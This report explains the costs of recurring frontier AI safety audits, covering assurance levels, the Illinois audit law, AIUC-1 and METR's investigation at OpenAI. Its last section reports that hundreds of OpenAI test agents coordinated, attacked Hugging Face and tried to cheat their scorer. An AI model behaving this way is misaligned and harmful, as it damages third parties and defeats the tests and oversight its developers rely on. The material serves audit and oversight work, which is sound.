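# What a recurring AI safety audit costs: scoping, evaluator access, remediation, retesting and evidence retention

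## What a recurring AI safety audit is, and what its budget contains

In a recurring AI safety audit, an independent organisation examines an AI developer's systems and safety practices on a schedule, and again after any material change. A change to a model, its safeguards or its use is material if it is large enough to put the earlier conclusion in doubt. Later audits build on earlier ones, as a company's yearly financial audits do. These audits mainly concern developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

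Such audits are still new, and nobody appears to have published a dataset of what they cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen authors from universities, research institutes and evaluation organisations, observes that developers typically share non-public material with assessors under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This partly explains the lack of cost data. Anyone drawing up a budget has to combine expert estimates, published prices, the bills for individual test runs and fee data from older kinds of audit. Those figures are easy to misread without knowing which activity each one covers.

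### Evaluation, verification and audit

In an evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks or prompts and scores its responses. In verification, the verifier looks for evidence that a developer's claim is true. In an audit, the auditor uses non-public information to judge the developer's systems and practices against a standard.

Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. An evaluator can write a thousand such requests, send them to the public product and count the refusals. A verifier would want the developer's own test logs and some proof that customers now use the version that was tested. An auditor would probably do some of both, then investigate questions that prompting the model can't answer, such as whether 99 percent meets the threshold in the developer's own safety policy, who had the authority to hold back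 the release, and whether staff followed the policy the last time a refusal rate was low.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a combination of the other two activities, in which outsiders check a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and conduct against the relevant standards. Auditors do both using "deep, secure access" to non-public information. The audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

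People use these terms more loosely in public debate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any work by outside parties who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. That broad term is reasonable for a survey of policy proposals but a poor basis for a price. A developer could keep a promise of an "independent assessment" by buying either a short run of prompts against its public product or months of interviews and document review.

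### What the auditor gets to see

The usual terms for access describe how much of a model an outsider can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Any paying customer has this access through the model's programming interface, or API. The main expense is usage, which a developer can cover by granting API credits (prepaid use of the model). People normally value these credits at list price, so a grant of $100,000 in credits usually costs the developer less than $100,000.

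Grey-box access also shows the auditor part of the model's workings, such as reasoning text that customers never see or the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it handles a prompt. The auditor can then look for capabilities that the model does not display in its answers. The weights are also what a thief would most want to steal, so someone has to pay for a secure room, a supervised machine or some other arrangement that lets the auditor work on them without taking a copy.

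All of this concerns the model, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see the company's training processes, its records of how it allocates computing power, and its governance records, and to interview its staff. Reading board minutes takes almost no computing power, but it takes up the time of lawyers, managers and safety researchers. An auditor with full access to the model's weights may still not have seen any of the minutes.

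### One round of the cycle

The audit starts with scoping, in which the auditor and developer agree which systems, company practices and risks it will cover, over what period, and against which standard. They then arrange access, which includes the contract and confidentiality terms, accounts and credentials, and any hardware or office space the auditor needs. The auditor then tests the models, reads the documents, interviews staff and writes a report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors at this point, without letting the company influence the conclusions. They expect the board and executives to receive the full report, and the public to receive a summary or a redacted copy.

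If the auditor finds a fault, the developer has to correct it, which is called remediation. That can mean rewriting a procedure in an afternoon or retraining part of a model. A retest then checks that the fix works and has broken nothing else. If the fix fails, the two sides repeat both steps, so a single fault can lead to several retests. Meanwhile, both sides keep the evidence, which includes the auditor's working papers (the record of tests, evidence and reasoning behind the report), the logs and, where a later check would need it, the tested version of the model.

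An audit may need to be repeated sooner than scheduled. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them while users change how they behave. They propose deep periodic examination of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture; a review whenever a major release or serious incident occurs; and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Under this plan, the developer's release schedule determines a good part of the audit's cost, and the auditor cannot know that schedule in advance.

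### The cost identity

For a single year, the cost of the whole cycle is a sum:

yearly cost = scoping + access + first testing + remediation + (number of retests × cost of each retest) + retention

"First testing" here includes document review, interviews and report writing. The table shows who does the work for each term and how the first year differs from later ones.

| Term | Who does the work | Set-up or recurring |
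|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditor, with the developer's legal and safety staff | Mostly set-up, with a shorter revision each round |
| Access | Developer's engineers and security staff, then the auditor | Mostly set-up; credits and upkeep recur |
| First testing | Auditor, with computing power and staff time from the developer | Recurs each round; designing new tests is partly set-up |
| Remediation | Developer | Recurs, in proportion to what the auditor finds |
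| Retests | Auditor, with computing power | Recur with each fix and each material change |
| Retention | Auditor and developer | Recurs, and grows as records pile up |

The developer normally pays a fee for the auditor's working hours. Computing expenses can appear in either side's accounts, because the developer may provide credits or machine time free of charge, or the auditor may buy usage at list price and pass the expense on. The developer's own staff time is the hardest expense to see because no one invoices for it. An engineer who spends three weeks preparing a secure environment draws the same salary as before, so the expense shows up, if at all, as other work that did not get done.

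"The cost of the audit" has at least two meanings. A finance officer may mean only the fee, while the head of a safety team may mean the entire sum, including the engineers' time and the repairs. The fee can be a small part of the total if the auditor had deep access and found a lot, or most of it if the auditor only sent prompts to a public product and found little. The fee covers the auditor's hours on scoping, access, first testing and retests, so adding it to the sum as a seventh term would count those hours twice.

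The identity includes remediation because the developer must pay for it in the year the report arrives. However, the audit doesn't necessarily cause that expense. A broken safeguard costs about the same to repair whoever discovers it, and the developer might have found the fault itself a month later. A comparison of what audits cost with what they achieve should therefore leave out repairs that would have happened anyway, though nobody can directly observe how much those repairs cost.

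Retests are the only term with a multiplier, so even a cheap test can become a large item when repeated. If each retest costs 25% as much as the first testing and the auditor returns every quarter, a year's four retests cost as much as the first testing. Quarterly retesting is already on the market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint product from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, a long-established examination of a service company's controls over data, with technical tests of the agents, and the assessors repeat those technical tests every quarter.

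### Who must have an audit: Illinois

One US state, Illinois, has made such an audit compulsory through its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York have similar transparency laws, but according to a July client briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), only Illinois adds a third-party audit.

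A "large frontier developer" must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The count of operations includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

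The price of the audit depends a good deal on which obligations it covers. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor examines compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10. That section obliges the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and to make no materially false statements about any of this. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the compulsory audit does not cover them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations generally.

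The statute also sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. An auditor who keeps to the statute has no reason to examine everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

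The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over implementation, and set out the method and information behind its conclusions. These provisions do not require the auditor to test a model. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but that work is a separate engagement and may be billed separately. A developer could therefore meet the Illinois duty with a first-testing term that covers almost entirely document review and interviews.

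Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment or its amount depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to review materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These protections are understandable but likely to add to the auditor's hours.

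The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for years.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected the audit to cost more. The Act does not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations or to retest. They still have a reason to fix problems, because failing to follow their own framework is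 a violation, and the auditor's description of the failure goes to the Attorney General. The next annual audit can then serve as an informal retest, though it may come up to a year later.

Large frontier developers will incur some costs before 2028. From 1 January 2027 they must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a pro rata share of what the state spends on administering the Act, which is separate from the auditor's fee. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the audit duty begins, which would be a set-up cost. It is unclear what period the first compulsory audit should cover, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited begin on the same day, and the Illinois General Assembly did not specify an audit period.

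### Promises and pending bills

On 29 September 2026, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the findings and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

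The term "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to let signatories choose work at very different prices. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could comply with work of very different rigour. The objection is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter definitions.

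The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), one of two related texts in Congress, is a discussion draft dated 2 June. DLA Piper explains that the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire to perform audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would be semi-annual, twice the Illinois frequency, and that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. A freeze of that length could still be in force when the first Illinois audits are due.

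*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that this draft led to a narrower, stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill dates from 23 July and has sponsors from both parties. It would set uniform national standards, meant to avoid differing state rules, and impose duties that vary with the size of the developer, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Neither the draft nor the bill had become law by 17 September 2026. House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

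If a federal audit requirement passes, developers may not have to pay for two audits, even if the Illinois law survives. Illinois officials can designate a federal law whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it intends to follow that law then counts as compliant in Illinois to the extent that it meets the federal requirements.

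## Scope: expert estimates and published prices

The Illinois Act specifies which obligations the auditor checks and which kinds of catastrophe count. The developer and the auditor have to agree on the rest of the audit's scope. In a voluntary audit they have to agree on all of it, including which models and versions to test, which risks to look for, whether to include governance and internal use, what period to cover and which criteria to apply. Some of these choices mainly add computing, while others add specialists, staff time or more sensitive access.

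### How each choice adds work

Even counting the models takes some work because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a frontier developer keeps many kinds: checkpoints (copies saved during training), research models that never leave the company, preview builds for partners and versions adapted for a single customer. A model's behaviour also depends on its settings, such as its standing instructions, content filters and the tools it can use. An auditor who tested three versions, each with safeguards on and off, for four kinds of risk would run 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 sets of tests, and a fourth version would add eight more.

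Those eight extra sets would mostly add computing costs and some analysis, because the auditor can reuse the same questions. A fifth kind of risk would add only six sets but would probably cost more, because the auditor would have to design new tests and find someone qualified to judge the answers. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to bring in subcontractors for subjects such as biological weapons, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. Even the test questions and answer keys in that field can be too dangerous to publish, so they need to be kept secure.

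A developer that limits the audit to risks named in law needs fewer specialists, but how many fewer depends on the law. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with existing rules and found that the California and New York laws fully include information security, partly include deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully includes the first three categories and partly includes social effects. They also checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list fits past incidents, but not that it will fit new ones.

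Reviewing governance adds weeks of reading and interviews, but the auditor learns who wrote each document and under what incentives, and can better judge how far to trust it. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to check more of the technical evidence directly or accept a weaker conclusion.

Access costs more when an audit covers models the developer uses internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that these models are more capable than public ones, get little outside scrutiny, and often have access to training infrastructure, model weights and security controls. An auditor who examines them therefore has to work inside some of the company's most sensitive systems. The law may not settle whether the audit has to include them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting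 it into service, which may cover internal deployment, but nobody has yet tested the boundaries. Whatever the law requires, the contract should state whether the audit includes internal models.

A conclusion about a whole year needs more evidence than a conclusion about one day, because the auditor has to sample logs and decisions from throughout the year and establish which versions were in use when.

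Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. The auditor can use the developer's own safety policy, which makes the work cheaper but lets the developer choose the criteria. Otherwise the auditor has to assemble criteria from laws, standards and expert opinion, and the first client may pay for that work.

### What the scoping work takes

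The clearest public descriptions of scoping come from firms that audit against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a company database. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a first phase in which the auditor and client define the agent, identify the people responsible for it, review the system's architecture and list the evidence the auditor will need. This phase produces an agreed scope, a project plan and a first list of gaps. For a client with several agents, Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) recommends starting with the riskiest, those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. Neither firm states how many hours this phase takes.

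The same work is bigger for a frontier developer because someone must first inventory the portfolio. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This adds hours at the start but makes it harder for either side to explain away a bad result.

They also want auditors to be free to change the scope during the work, because important problems may emerge only then. That is sensible, but it makes a fixed price difficult. An auditor on a fixed fee has to investigate any worrying finding at their own expense, which discourages further investigation, while an hourly fee leaves the developer with an open-ended bill. A fixed fee plus a reserve that the auditor may spend without the developer's approval would share the risk but require a larger budget.

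### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these choices into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access the auditor has at the level below.

| Level | Length | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through the API, with reasoning text and output probabilities; control over safety filters; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave); interviews with key staff |
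| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; incident and decision records | Repeating a sample of the developer's own tests; extensive red-teaming; interviews across departments; checking that the tested model is the one in use |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous access to internal communications about safety; authority to examine anything | Automated monitoring; research on the models' internal workings; review of major decisions as they happen |
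| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; short-notice inspection of sites; full access for several independent teams | Checks on computing hardware, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "black-box", which can mislead a buyer. An AAL-1 auditor can see the model's reasoning and output probabilities and switch off its safety filters, none of which an ordinary customer can usually do. A developer that offers only its public API gives an auditor less access than AAL-1.

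At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss capabilities that require skilled prompting, staff practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

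An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, which can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results, and staff who ignore policy in the areas the auditor sampled. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving anyone, so a hidden training run would probably escape notice. Even so, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope at AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the existing literature.

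At AAL-3, the whole company is in scope unless someone shows a reason to leave part of it out. The auditor can detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs if the records of computing use are good enough. A company that had compromised the monitoring equipment could still deceive the auditor at AAL-3, but AAL-4 is meant to catch it. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to check, for example, an agreement between the United States and China. They think only new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography would get past the auditors.

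They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 with some investment. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that time, but thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

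### What the levels might cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost around $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates, made "with very high uncertainty", and say the cost depends on the scope.

They don't break the figures down by staff, daily rates or computing, or state whether the figures include API credits or the developer's own staff time. They do expect higher levels to take up more of both the company's and the auditor's capacity. It is safest to read the figures as covering the auditor's engagement but not remediation. A developer that budgets $500,000 for an AAL-1 audit should assume that its engineers' and lawyers' time is an additional cost.

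The estimates also use different units, with AAL-1 and AAL-2 priced per engagement and the two highest levels priced per year. Suppose a developer releases three major systems in a year and buys an AAL-1 audit of each. At the estimated prices it would spend $900,000 to $1.8 million, at least as much as the low estimate for an AAL-2 audit, and still learn little about the company as a whole. The total would be lower if the auditor could reuse tests and contracts, but the lowest level isn't necessarily the cheapest for a company with frequent releases.

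The AAL-1 estimate draws on the most experience, because evaluators have already done similar work. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. The estimate for the top two levels is much weaker. Nobody had done an audit at either level, and it's hard to see why AAL-4, which requires several independent teams and destructive hardware tests, would cost about the same as AAL-3.

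Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, so they are well placed to know what such work takes. They would also benefit from a larger market, but it is unclear whether that would raise or lower their estimates, since a low estimate makes compulsory audits look affordable and a high one supports higher fees.

Brundage and colleagues expect automation and the reuse of infrastructure to reduce the cost of a given level, but they add that higher stakes may justify more computing for each audit, which could cancel the saving. For now, a finance officer can use the estimates to expect an AAL-1 bill in the hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than the tens of thousands, but not to judge whether a quote of $450,000 is a good one.

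### AIUC-1: a narrower product on a fixed cycle

AIUC-1 has a more predictable scope. Its customers are usually companies that sell or use AI agents, often built on another developer's model. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

Schellman describes four steps after scoping. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, help the client close them, and test the agent against realistic attacks. An accredited auditor then reviews the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman says the whole process takes around four to eight weeks for most organisations.

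Those weeks include some of the remediation, so they are not comparable with the few weeks of an AAL-1 audit. Depending on the client's safeguards and preparation, remediation might take anywhere from almost none to most of that time, with the rest spent on testing and evidence. Some clients will also pay for help beforehand. Consultants on Amazon's AWS marketplace offer to work out whether AIUC-1 suits a company and what it must fix before the formal audit.

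A client must renew the certificate every year, according to the same AWS listing. The auditor reviews the operational controls once a year, but the agent must be tested at least every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of these quarterly tests, in which a third party must check how well the system resists producing harmful answers, answers outside its intended purpose, and other outputs that the client has classed as high-risk. A yearly budget therefore needs to cover one review of controls and at least four rounds of testing.

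Sensiba explains that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a client may have to meet new requirements between certificates.

Schellman and Sensiba describe all this without giving a price, and both invite readers to contact them. Competition may eventually make prices easier to find. Sensiba names five other firms in the market: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November 2026 that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation. Zeltser worries about what these firms will compete on. The client chooses its auditor, and he notes that promises of "fast and easy" work have already hurt the credibility of SOC reports.

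His larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on insurance claims if it certified unsafe agents. That incentive is real, but it covers only the harms AIUC insures.

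The joint product from AICPA and AIUC widens the scope by adding a SOC 2 examination. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" is generous, because the product covers data controls and tests of chosen agents, but not how a frontier developer trains its models or decides to release them.

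### ISO/IEC 42001 and New York's bias audits

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation sets AI policies, assigns responsibility and handles risk. The auditor certifies this management system and does not need to attack a model. Sensiba notes that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. A certified company could still have an unsafe product, though it should have a process for discovering that.

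Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, so the bill varies over the cycle. Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates and set their own fees, which depend largely on the size of the organisation and the number of its sites. Auditors have also only recently become available. Sensiba says that ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024.

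New York City's bias audits have a much narrower scope. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's rules prescribe the main calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity.

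An auditor with clean data can do this arithmetic quickly, and any two audits use the same measure. Under certain conditions, several employers can rely on one audit of the same tool, which spreads the cost. The city does not fix a fee, and much of the work is getting usable data from employers. The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates or how well it protects their personal data. For a frontier developer, it mainly shows how cheap comparison becomes once a regulator has chosen a single number.

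### The EU's early estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, with verification adding €3,000 to €7,500. "High-risk" meant systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. The proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so these figures are not direct estimates of what frontier audits cost.

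They do show how scope can change an estimate. The study behind the proposal, by Andrea Renda and colleagues, also calculated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, then warned that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That is almost exactly the top of the set-up range plus one year's maintenance. Members of the original research team objected that many companies would already have such a system.

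Both sides used the same study. The lower figure was the extra cost of one product for a company that already had good procedures, and the higher figure was the cost of building those procedures from nothing. The cost of a frontier developer's first audit depends on the same difference. If the developer already keeps decision records and tracks its computing, an AAL-2 auditor mostly has to read those records. Otherwise, someone has to create them before the auditor can start.

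### How broad should the audit be?

A narrow audit is easier to buy because the auditor can quote a price, a small team can do the work, and customers can compare one result with another. Desai adds that it would be unfair if smaller firms couldn't afford assurance, and that this would leave gaps across the market. She wants expectations to match the risk.

Desai warns that customers may mistake an audit's limited findings for a broader endorsement. Zeltser argues that AIUC-1 allows this mistake because it doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. A customer could see the certificate and then buy a different agent from the same company.

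Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole company. The auditor may test the well-behaved flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others. The public product may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not. They note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and a test of the public product would not have revealed that weakness.

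The research on how components interact supports their concern but also shows that the methods are new. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that treat the integration of components as central. Few of the measures in those 58 target risks specific to integration, and the audits fall well short of what auditors in older fields would expect. Davis and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize integration. A buyer could also conclude that auditors still have to invent much of a broad audit, which makes it hard to price.

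Broad audits are also hard to staff because they require expertise in AI evaluation, information security, governance and particular dangers such as biological weapons, and few organisations have all of it. Brundage and colleagues propose teams drawn from several firms, but warn that responsibility can become diluted and quality uneven. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit. This rule is sensible, but it would shrink an already small pool of candidates and probably raise fees.

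The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Brundage and colleagues accept narrow audits as a starting point, and their own AAL-1 covers a single system. They ask the auditor to state what was left out and why, and to present the conclusion as one part of a larger picture. Zeltser similarly advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered. A corporate customer with a security team can do that, but a member of the public who reads a one-page summary probably can't. This is a reason to expect broader coverage from audits meant to reassure the public.

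How broad an audit should be also depends on the company. For a firm that runs one customer-service agent on someone else's model, a narrow certificate covers much of what the firm controls. Brundage and colleagues argue that such an audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, but one audit of that model could serve thousands of firms that build on it. The case for a broad audit is much stronger for a frontier developer, because a product test doesn't cover its weights, internal models or release decisions. A developer that can't afford to have everything examined in the first year can still pay for a complete inventory during scoping, have the riskiest systems tested first, and have the auditor list the rest in the report as unexamined.

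## Evaluator access: what real engagements have taken

Several evaluators have published accounts of the access developers gave them in 2026. These include the number of people, the length of the stay, the terms for publication and, in one case, an estimated computing bill. Most of these engagements were shorter or narrower than a full audit, so they are more useful for pricing single items in a budget than for pricing a whole audit.

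### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified vulnerability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as specified, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer.

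Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started a planned two-day visit to its offices that evening. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August because their draft reports had raised questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets and what was missing from them. They published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement.

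The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine four subjects that an auditor of the whole company would probably start with: how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how OpenAI planned to fix the problem.

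OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request any further data. They also could not query the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would repeat the behavior they had read about.

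A day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such an investigation needs. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. The investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

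The evaluators also got the data in stages, which wasted some of their time. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They got the larger set only for the third visit and could not repeat all of their earlier experiments on it. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of the agents' project, when it was the name of an agent. A developer that prepares the full dataset before the evaluators arrive will use more of its engineers' time at the start, but the evaluators will have less work to redo.

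### The $400,000 computing bill

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free API credits. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of credits over the six days, or about $67,000 a day and about $300 per transcript.

The bill was high because there was too much material for three people to read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and the unit developers use to price usage). The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed layers of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

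The analysis wasn't very reliable. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. If an audit relies on AI to read logs, its budget should include human hours for checking the results.

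The investigators needed higher rate limits as well as credits. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If a typical transcript ran to five million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last, and each new question may need another pass. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that block requests about hacking, because they had interfered with the analysis.

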